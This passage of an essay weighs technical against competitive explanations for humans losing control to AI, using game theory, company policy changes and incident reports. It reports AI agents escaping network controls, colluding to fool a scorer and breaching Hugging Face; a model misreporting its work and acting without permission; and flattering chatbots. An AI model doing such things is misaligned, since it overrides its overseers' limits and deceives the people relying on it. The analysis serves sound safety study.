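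The result can change if the companies face the same choice every year. Each can then keep oversight as long as the other does, and hand off for good after the first breach. This threat works only if they care enough about future payoffs. Let *d* be the weight of next year's payoff relative to this year's. If *d* is 0.5, next year counts half as much as this year, and the year after counts a quarter as much.

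Keeping oversight forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A company that hands off now earns 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which adds up to 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping oversight is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more:

| Weight on next year | Keep oversight | Hand off now |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 5 | 5.33 |
| **0.5** | 6 | 6 |
| **0.6** | 7.5 | 7 |

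Even if both companies give future payoffs enough weight for human oversight to last, it might not, because if each expects the other to hand control to AI, both will. That weight depends on a company's chances of survival as well as its patience. A company that expects to be bankrupt next year has little reason to care about next year's payoff.

The threat works only if the victim can catch up. Suppose an early lead is permanent, so that the first company to hand off earns 4 every year and the other earns 1. Even a very patient company would then gain by handing off first, because 4 a year is always better than 3.

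In an intermediate case, the lead has some chance of becoming permanent, and otherwise the rival catches up after a year. If that chance is 25 percent, oversight lasts only if *d* is at least 0.67. If it is 50 percent or more, oversight fails for any *d* below 1. Even patient owners could therefore race if they thought a few months' lead had an even chance of becoming permanent.

Secrecy has a similar but weaker effect. If a company can hand off for two years before its rival notices, *d* has to be at least 0.71, and with five years it has to be at least 0.87.

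### Changing the AI or changing the owner

The payoffs in the game are easier to interpret if we split them into money and the value of oversight. Suppose each company initially earns 2 in money. Oversight is worth another 1 to an owner who keeps it. A company that hands off alone takes 2 from its rival, because it works faster. These assumptions produce all four payoffs in the first table.

Making the AI faithful doesn't change the payoffs if the AI still has to wait for people to approve what it does, because the company that stops waiting still takes 2 from the other. Faithful AI helps if it makes oversight quick, for example by explaining its plans so clearly that a manager can review them in minutes. If the advantage of handing off alone falls from 2 to 0.5, a company whose rival keeps oversight earns 3 by keeping it too and 2.5 by handing off. If the rival hands off, the company earns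 2.5 by keeping oversight and 2 by handing off. Both companies therefore keep oversight without any agreement.

Oversight doesn't have to be free, but its cost has to fall below what it is worth to the owner. This cost is a form of the alignment tax, and if the competition argument is right, people will lose control unless the tax falls.

Davidson and Greenblatt would emphasize that a sufficiently faithful AI also avoids the loss. If owners lose no control by handing decisions to it, both companies will hand off and still get 3 each. They still compete, but there is no loss to prevent. Supporters of the competition version therefore have to explain what people lose by handing decisions to a faithful AI.

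A new owner faces the same payoffs unless she wants something different or the rules change. Suppose workers take over company A and value oversight at 3 instead of 1. They will keep oversight whatever B does. But if B hands off, the workers' payoff of 3 is entirely the value they place on oversight. They earn no money while B earns 4, so they may not stay in business for long.

A single owner of both companies, however, would keep oversight in both, because she would earn 6 in total that way, compared with 5 if one company gave it up and 4 if both did. Concentrated ownership would solve the competition problem here, even though it is the main danger in the ownership version. Breaking up a large AI company could spread power more widely but also make the race harder to stop.

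A law could have the same effect without a merger. If the government imposes a fine of more than 1 on any company that hands off, both companies keep oversight. Each ends up with 3 instead of 2, so both should welcome the fine as long as it applies to both.

### What people lose by handing off to faithful AI

David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit, tries to explain the loss in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks people will trade long-term control for short-term power. A ruler might accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases.

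Once some people accept such deals, others come under pressure to follow. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that makes the deal grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 8 percent. After 50 years the first is two and a half times as large as the second. The second could lose its market or its independence long before the deal harms the first.

Davidson replied that the story seems to involve misalignment, since the ruler could hand over to an AI that represents his interests. Krueger disagreed. He thinks people may face real trade-offs and choose selfish, short-term goals, and may even build power-seeking AI on purpose. But he said his "true objection" is that he expects safe AI to perform much worse, so companies would use misaligned AI even though researchers had found a way to align AI.

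His position is therefore less of an alternative to the technical diagnosis than it first appears. If safe AI performed as well as any other, it is hard to see what the ruler would gain by promising his domain to an AI with goals of its own. The deal makes most sense where the alignment tax is high. Competition would still explain why people give up so much, but better engineering could reduce how much they have to give up.

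Kulveit gives a different explanation that doesn't depend on a high alignment tax. He expects that institutions' AI systems will serve the institutions themselves, not the people who nominally lead them. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from organizations that collected customs for the king from about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say in the collection and could use the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say.

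Kulveit thinks that the heads of companies and states are often closer to servants of their organizations than to masters. If a chief executive refuses to make a profitable change, the board may replace her with someone who will. If the company's AI follows the company's interests, the chief executive can't use it to hold the company back.

He then asks whose orders a government's AI would follow. If it serves the state as a whole, people may end up only approving what it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which he expects officials and citizens to resist. An AI that refuses a president's illegal orders would protect people from her, as in the earlier example of a president who wants to stay in office, but others still might not be able to tell the AI what to do.

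Davidson reasonably asks why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that serves the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. An institution's goals come only from its rules, its habits and the people in it, so somebody has to decide what "serving the institution" means when engineers train the AI. Citizens could keep real influence if they could change that decision later through elections and courts. Kulveit's warning is more convincing about companies, because their owners and customers reward them for growth and can leave if growth stops.

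He extends the argument to ordinary people in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). In his example, individuals start with 60 percent of the agency in the world, and corporations and states have 20 percent each. Every individual then gets a faithful personal AI, but corporations and states get AI too, and can afford better systems. If those systems made corporations and states twice as effective relative to individuals, the individuals' share would fall to about 43 percent.

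Today someone who sues a large company faces better lawyers, but they are human, and she may outsmart them. Kulveit doubts that a cheap AI could outsmart an expensive one. He also expects a company's AI systems to share information and coordinate more easily than millions of personal AIs with different goals. He still wants people to have their own AI representatives, but thinks people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

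One commenter proposed a government-run system that gives each citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and these representatives would debate in something like a giant parliament. The commenter conceded that the government would have to ban more powerful private AI for this to work. Another argued that personal AI systems with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies wouldn't have all the advantage.

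Experiments could help settle this. Kulveit's research group tried to have AI systems of different strengths bargain with one another, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

### Whether kings lost power by drift or by force

Kulveit's tax example is part of a larger argument about monarchy. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud asked how kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads with very little room to maneuver. Kulveit and Duvenaud both use the example of kings to warn today's leaders that a person can keep his title and palace while his decisions stop mattering.

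A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings lost their power through violence or the threat of it. Charles I of England tried to rule against Parliament, and his opponents beheaded him. James II tried again and lost his throne to a successor who accepted tighter limits. The French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, knowing what had happened to others. By this analogy, AI would take over violently in some countries and others would then surrender peacefully, which is much closer to the older fear of AI revolt than to gradual disempowerment.

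Another commenter replied that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. They depended on nobles, who accepted the crown because it settled their disputes and who could remove an unpopular king. When kings later gained real power, that justification disappeared. This supports Kulveit's view that a nominal ruler may serve the institution he heads.

Persuasion may have mattered too. The commenter who stressed violence also noted that most of the best writers were not aristocrats, and that kings read them and sometimes came to agree with them. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. AI could write persuasively for any side, so people who fund only 1 percent of that writing might still make their case as engagingly as those who fund the other 99 percent.

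The violent episodes show that rulers notice large losses of power and fight back, which counts against the idea that leaders would drift into irrelevance without realizing it, although Charles I noticed and still lost. The analogy is weaker evidence about competition than either side suggests, because these kings lost to their own subjects. Supporting the competition version would require evidence that countries whose kings gave up power defeated countries whose kings kept it.

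### Whether a few rivals can agree

Davidson expects the few leading states and companies to cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly. He thinks they care enough about the future, in the game's terms, to keep oversight. He adds that truthful AI could help them reach agreements. Since the danger would grow gradually, people could also study it as it appeared and respond better than they can now.

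He supplies several objections to his own view while making the best case for the other side:

- *Numbers.* The people who would have to agree might include hundreds of senior company employees, officials and owners. Checks and balances make democracies slower to commit to anything.
- *Motives.* Leaders might expect to live comfortably even if humanity lost control in the long run, so their selfish reasons to stop would be weak.
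- *Grievances.* People sometimes refuse deals that would benefit both sides because they consider the other side wicked.
- *Verification.* One country's AI can't confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data. The second country won't allow this, because it can't be sure what the first country's AI would pass on.

The last objection matters most for the game, because the threat of retaliation works only if each side can tell when the other has broken the agreement. If a company could hide a handoff for five years, it would have to care much more about the future to have a reason to keep its promise than if its rivals would notice within a year.

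Krueger adds that rivals may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. In the game, two companies get 2 each if they race and 6 to share if they reach an agreement. Any division that leaves each with more than 2 is better for both, but one may hold out for 3.9 while the other insists on an equal split.

Davidson still expects power to be concentrated enough for the leaders to agree fairly easily. His case is strong if they can inspect one another's systems and recover when one of them breaks a promise. It is much weaker if a short lead could become permanent, and waiting until the problem became visible would then also be dangerous.

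### When protection by the state creates dependence on the state

If people can't protect themselves in the market, the state could tax AI profits and share the money. Kulveit objects that this shifts the burden to the state instead of removing it. People would rely on the state both to collect the money and to protect any property they own, so they would have less to fall back on if the state later served them badly.

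Suppose one person earns $40,000 in wages and gets $5,000 from the government, while another gets all of her $45,000 from the government. If the government halves its payments, the first person loses $2,500 and the second loses $22,500. The first can also strike or move to a country that needs workers.

Davidson replied that people already depend completely on the state to enforce their property rights, so he doesn't see why a change from wages to capital income would make the state more important. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

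Davidson also proposes reducing this dependence by having the state give everyone a one-time grant from AI taxes, which they would have to invest and could spend only the returns from. Unlike payments from a public fund, this income wouldn't rely on a new political decision every year, so it would be harder to cut quietly in an annual budget. Courts and police would still have to protect people's investments from a government or company that wanted them.

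Despite this objection, people would be better off with redistribution than with neither wages nor payments. But redistribution moves the danger to competition between states, which may be harder to control because no authority can fine the great powers the way a government can fine a company that breaks a rule. A state that spends less on its citizens can spend more on computing and weapons, so rivals that want to keep up might cut their own payments, much as the stricter countries loosen their rules in Critch's third story.

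### What AI companies said and did in 2026

The heads of AI companies have often said, including several times in 2026, that they can't slow down alone. But one of the leading companies slowed down that year.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities in its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is what the competition argument predicts, since the company promised to pause only when it could do so without losing its position.

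The new policy relies more on published goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal the company set in February to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's reward program for finding such flaws. Anthropic reported that it met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal may have made its models safer, but it didn't commit the company to stop if the method fell short.

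The pace of AI development became a topic in its own right during the summer. A July letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and on September 12 Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, a step it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment.

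The US government didn't offer the companies a binding rule. Within days of the essay, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that the president had rejected AI guardrails. On September 29 he and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord under which the companies police themselves. In terms of the game, the companies promised to keep oversight, but none has to pay a fine for breaking that promise.

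In October, Anthropic returned to the question its February revision had left open. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a new roadmap in which the company says that rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development.

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI for research on future models. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays".

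Anthropic is using the six weeks to improve safety and security. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that dozens of employees have moved to this work, more than 100 will follow, and Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress. He says no particular incident caused the delay. He also went further than the September accord by calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organizations.

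As of early December, Anthropic had not restored its old promise, but it had delayed its own training without a law or a binding agreement with its rivals. The delay is evidence against the strictest form of the competition version, in which a company that slows down at all quickly falls too far behind to recover. It is not strong evidence against a milder form, because six weeks may be too short for rivals to gain much, and a company near the front can withstand a delay that a weaker one can't.

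Companies' statements about their constraints are even weaker evidence. An owner who can't stop alone would say so, but so would one who doesn't want to stop and wants an excuse. If the first would say it with 90 percent probability and the second with 80 percent, and both kinds of owner seemed equally likely beforehand, hearing it would raise the probability of real constraint only from 50 to about 53 percent.

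A call for regulation is similarly ambiguous. A constrained company should want a rule that binds everyone, as in the game with the fine. But a company that wants to protect its position might also want rules if smaller competitors would find them harder to meet.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), questions whether Anthropic had to join the race. The company says it wants a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because other companies have to match them. Amodei gives recruitment as an example. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in that practice.

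If this works, competition can sometimes reward caution. Critch notes that industries have raced to the top as well as to the bottom. But Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it, and that the company could set an example from second place. He considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

Amodei himself writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies have no choice. It fits the more limited claim that companies can choose how carefully to develop AI but can't safely stop competing.

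Anthropic's owners also changed when it went public on November 19. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading before falling to about $1.3 trillion. Public shareholders could make delays harder to sustain if they care more about revenue than the earlier owners did. Yet Anthropic announced its pause eleven days after the listing.

January will be a better test than the essays. If Anthropic extends the delay while a rival is taking its customers, it will show that an owner can tolerate a real competitive loss. If it resumes training on schedule, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it finished the safety work or ran out of time.

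## What AI companies' own failures and fixes show about the cause

When an AI system misbehaves, the company that developed it sometimes explains publicly what went wrong. In each case, we can ask whether the AI departed from what the company wanted, whether the company knew how to fix it, and whether the company had a reason to. The problem is technical if the company wants to fix its AI but doesn't know how, and a matter of incentives if it knows how but gains by leaving the AI as it is.

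### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to its training. The company has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to write more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

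OpenAI had a chance to stop the update before launch. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The AI flattered users even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery. But OpenAI had also trained it to earn users' approval, and it did. The fix was easy because the company still had the earlier version and could restore it in about a day. This gave people a more balanced model while the company's owners and market stayed the same, which comes close to the test of changing only the AI. The technical diagnosis therefore fits in the removal sense.

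The decision to launch fits the political-economic diagnosis better, because users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. But it doesn't support the ownership version of that diagnosis, because ChatGPT's users might well have approved the update too if they had owned OpenAI and voted after trying it. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems like this even when user tests look good, but no outsider can enforce that promise.

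Customers can resist a change to a model, as GPT-4o's later history shows. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. The restored version was not the withdrawn April update, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style that some users had grown attached to.

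OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure may understate demand if it includes people on free accounts, since OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. Some users were so unhappy that they started building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could still use the model through the company's API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

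OpenAI backed down when many paying customers objected, but kept to its decision once few people used the model. Better engineering may have helped, because the company said improvements in newer models had made the switch possible.

### Conversations that users like and may regret

One bad update might be an accident. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for similar problems in ordinary use. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain wrote it while at Anthropic, with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

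Researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered in this sense.

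Researchers can't read a person's values off a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest on a scale from none through mild and moderate to severe:

| | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | The AI endorses a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
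| **Value judgments** | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| **Actions** | The user regularly hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

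Most distorted beliefs came from the AI agreeing with what users already thought, and it rarely invented them outright. Users typically looked for confirmation, got it and built on it. About 0.05 percent of conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 0.02 percent showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent messages the AI had written for them and then told it "it wasn't me".

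Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

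A company that trains on these ratings would therefore teach its model to avoid the harms that customers notice and might reinforce the ones they don't. But companies don't have to train on raw ratings. Anthropic uses preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to like them, and it trained the one in this study to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude generate prompts meant to elicit disempowering answers and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. Claude then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose the best. Giving the preference model more answers to choose from made little difference to the share of disempowering choices.

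So the preference model didn't share the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. A scorer that penalized disempowering answers could have chosen a better answer whenever Claude had written one. That suggests a design remedy, although nobody has shown here that it would work in real conversations or that users would keep using the resulting product.

The evidence has several weaknesses:

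- It covers one company's product, and other chatbots may behave quite differently.
- Claude did the rating. Its ratings were usually close to those of human raters, but the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.
- Each conversation stands alone, so someone who regretted a decision a month later would not show up.
- People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering answer.

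Disempowering potential also became more common in the rated sample over the year, but the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide changed.

This study gives some support to both diagnoses. The AI was less honest than its developer intended, which is a technical failure, and users' approval gives companies a reason to tolerate it. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, which neither diagnosis covers. If so, people could keep handing over their judgment even to a well-built AI from a company with no interest in keeping them hooked.

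### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Its AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behavior. Three investigators, including Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

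In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, helped one another cheat through an improvised message board. The agents had quickly found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject such answers. About 700 joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they most often did so to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

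All this effort didn't even help the agents cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer didn't check how the agents had found their answers. No owner, executive or engineer at the company wanted the attack or gained from it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring.

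OpenAI found part of the cause in its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for finishing tasks by unintended means. One agent had to recreate a piece of software but copied the original and got a high reward. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 93 percent of those that came up on the message board.

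This is the strongest of the four cases for the technical diagnosis, because the agents disobeyed and harmed their owner, while the ownership version assumes that AI obeys its owner. A state or a workers' cooperative that trained the same agents in the same way would presumably have had the same problem.

But OpenAI already had safeguards that could have helped. Customers use its models with instructions and controls that the company had left out of these tests. When OpenAI later tested the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also had a system for monitoring its agents' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since the company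 had improved the system using what it learned from the incident.

Staff had also seen warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service. The security team made repairs, and the tests resumed. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face until about a week after it happened.

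Either haste or poor communication would explain this record. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem didn't understand the importance of what the other team had seen in May. The company tested the models with fewer safeguards to find out what they could do. That is a good reason to let a model try things it would normally refuse, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the model's reasoning.

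Outside investigators haven't settled the question either. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior, mostly between July 7 and 13, and excluded how well the safeguards worked and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. METR has since called for investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. To find out what part competition played, investigators would also need to know why staff let the tests continue and whether a deadline influenced them.

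Once the attack was public, OpenAI had strong reasons to act. It paused some of its training, moved staff to safety work and extended its monitoring. It says these steps caused considerable cost and delay. The new monitoring was tested soon after, on September 20, when an agent in training got around another internet block and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alarm sounded after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

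Detection time had fallen from about a week to 15 minutes, but OpenAI still failed to keep its agents offline. Its response was also slow by a standard it had set in August for the most severe alarms, under which staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether this alarm was in that category.

### The release OpenAI gave up

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* describes this as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission.

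*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. The company wanted that persistence but also wanted the model to stay within its permissions. This is an alignment tax in practice, because customers get less work out of an agent if making it respect its limits also makes it give up sooner. OpenAI knew what was wrong with the model but apparently had no fix ready in time for October.

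OpenAI had good commercial and legal reasons to hold the model back. Few customers want an agent that misreports its own work. After the July attack, Alabama's attorney general had also sent the company a subpoena, and other states had told it to keep its documents. Customers and officials both favored caution, so it's unclear from the decision which of them mattered more.

OpenAI probably did not lose much by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which was an upgrade to a product it was already selling. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It did lose something, because the announcement came a day before its annual conference for developers, and it competes with Anthropic for their business.

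The decision is therefore evidence against the idea that competition forces a company to release whatever it has built. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival had a clearly better model on the market and OpenAI had only the flawed one to compete with it.

On the day of the announcement, an OpenAI spokesperson said that other models were in development and would come out soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company said it would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. The technical diagnosis gains support if those models stay within their permissions without becoming lazy. If they show the same faults and OpenAI releases them anyway because customers are leaving, that supports the view that competition is the cause.

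A strict standard for releases also leaves out models that a company doesn't plan to release. Jain said that OpenAI's bar is extremely high for models it ships to users, but the company never intended to release the model mainly responsible for attacking Hugging Face.

### When markets restrain an unfaithful agent

Hugging Face suffered from training decisions made at another company. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which such harm is common. It works as follows:

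1. Each firm's owner gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity.
2. The agent does useful work with part of it and diverts the rest to something that it values but the owner doesn't, such as passing a test without solving the problem.
3. The owner knows the agent's aims but can't control how it uses the capacity. She then hires workers to go with the useful part.
4. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the likelier a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output.

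The agent cares about both the firm's profit and its own score. If *a* is the useful capacity and *b* the diverted capacity, it maximizes

*m* × profit(*a*) + *ψ* × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after the common loss, *ψ* is the weight the agent puts on its score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly extra diversion stops being rewarding. The agent diverts capacity until the profit lost on the last unit equals the gain in its score.

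Falling wages discourage diversion. If agents everywhere do less useful work, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. With the values in Pinter's illustration, halving useful capacity would make an extra unit of it 59 percent more profitable at unchanged wages, and 74 percent more profitable once wages have fallen by 13 percent.

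If *ψ* is small enough, no agent diverts anything as long as it expects the others not to. So an agent can have the wrong aims and still do its job.

The common loss weakens this discipline, because it reduces profits but not the agent's score. An agent that has already passed its test doesn't lose the credit if the economy collapses afterwards. So if agents expect a lot of diversion, profits look less valuable and they divert more. The expectation can then fulfill itself. In Pinter's illustration, where the common loss destroys 99 percent of output, the same economy has three possible outcomes:

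| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity diverted** | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| **Chance of the common loss** | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| **Output before any loss** | 99 | 92 | 66 |
| **Expected output after the loss** | 86 | 16 | 1.5 |

Output would be 100 if nobody diverted anything. Pinter reports the diverted shares, and the other rows follow from the model's formulas. The middle outcome is unstable, so a small change in expectations would push the economy toward one of the other two.

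Investors add to the danger because each firm is too small to noticeably affect the common risk. Suppose there are 1,000 equal firms, and extra AI capacity would earn one of them $1 million but add $5 million to the expected common loss. That firm's share of the loss is only $5,000, so it invests. If all 1,000 firms do the same, each earns $1 million but has an expected loss of $5 million.

A small cut in every firm's AI capacity could therefore make people better off. Better checks on agents help less than expected, because more useful work raises wages again and weakens the discipline they provide. Pinter finds that firms could do better if they all moved money from AI capacity to checking together.

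These results don't support taxing AI in general. When Pinter adds a second industry, more AI in one can raise prices in the other and draw that industry's agents back to useful work. In that example, a small charge on AI capacity helps in one industry and does harm in the other.

Checking AI's work may also get harder over time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI makes work cheaper much faster than people can learn to check it, since checking takes human time. A firm can then profit by using unchecked agents while other people bear much of the risk. They propose liability rules that would make the firm pay for that risk.

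No one knows how close real economies are to the bad outcome. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak reassurance, because the estimates were guesses about systems like the models themselves.

Both diagnoses apply in this model economy. Agents that cared only about profit would divert nothing, however firms behaved. Firms would build less AI capacity if they had to pay for the harm they do to others, even if their agents remained unfaithful. The trouble comes from many separate owners each ignoring a shared risk, as in the competition version. The model can't test the ownership version because its firms are identical and it leaves out how profits are divided among people.

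The wage mechanism also requires that an unfaithful agent costs its owner income. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a test that earned no revenue, so their cheating could not reduce profits. Users liked GPT-4o's flattery when they first tried it, and a market would have rewarded OpenAI for supplying more.

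## What changes in ownership, law and bargaining have done with the same technology

Much the same kinds of oil wells, cranes and software have been used under very different rules about who owns them, who shares the profits and who can object to their use. Comparing these cases gives some evidence about how well institutional remedies work, because differences in technology can't explain most of the results.

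People can gain income, a say in decisions, or both. A say requires more than consultation. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation. At the bottom, authorities tell people what will happen. In the middle, they ask for opinions but are free to ignore them. People share or control the decision only at the top. By this standard, people who help design an AI system have real power only if they could also have stopped it from being built.

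### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 it has used part of the earnings to pay almost every resident an equal annual dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Texas and North Dakota pump oil with similar equipment but pay no such dividend.

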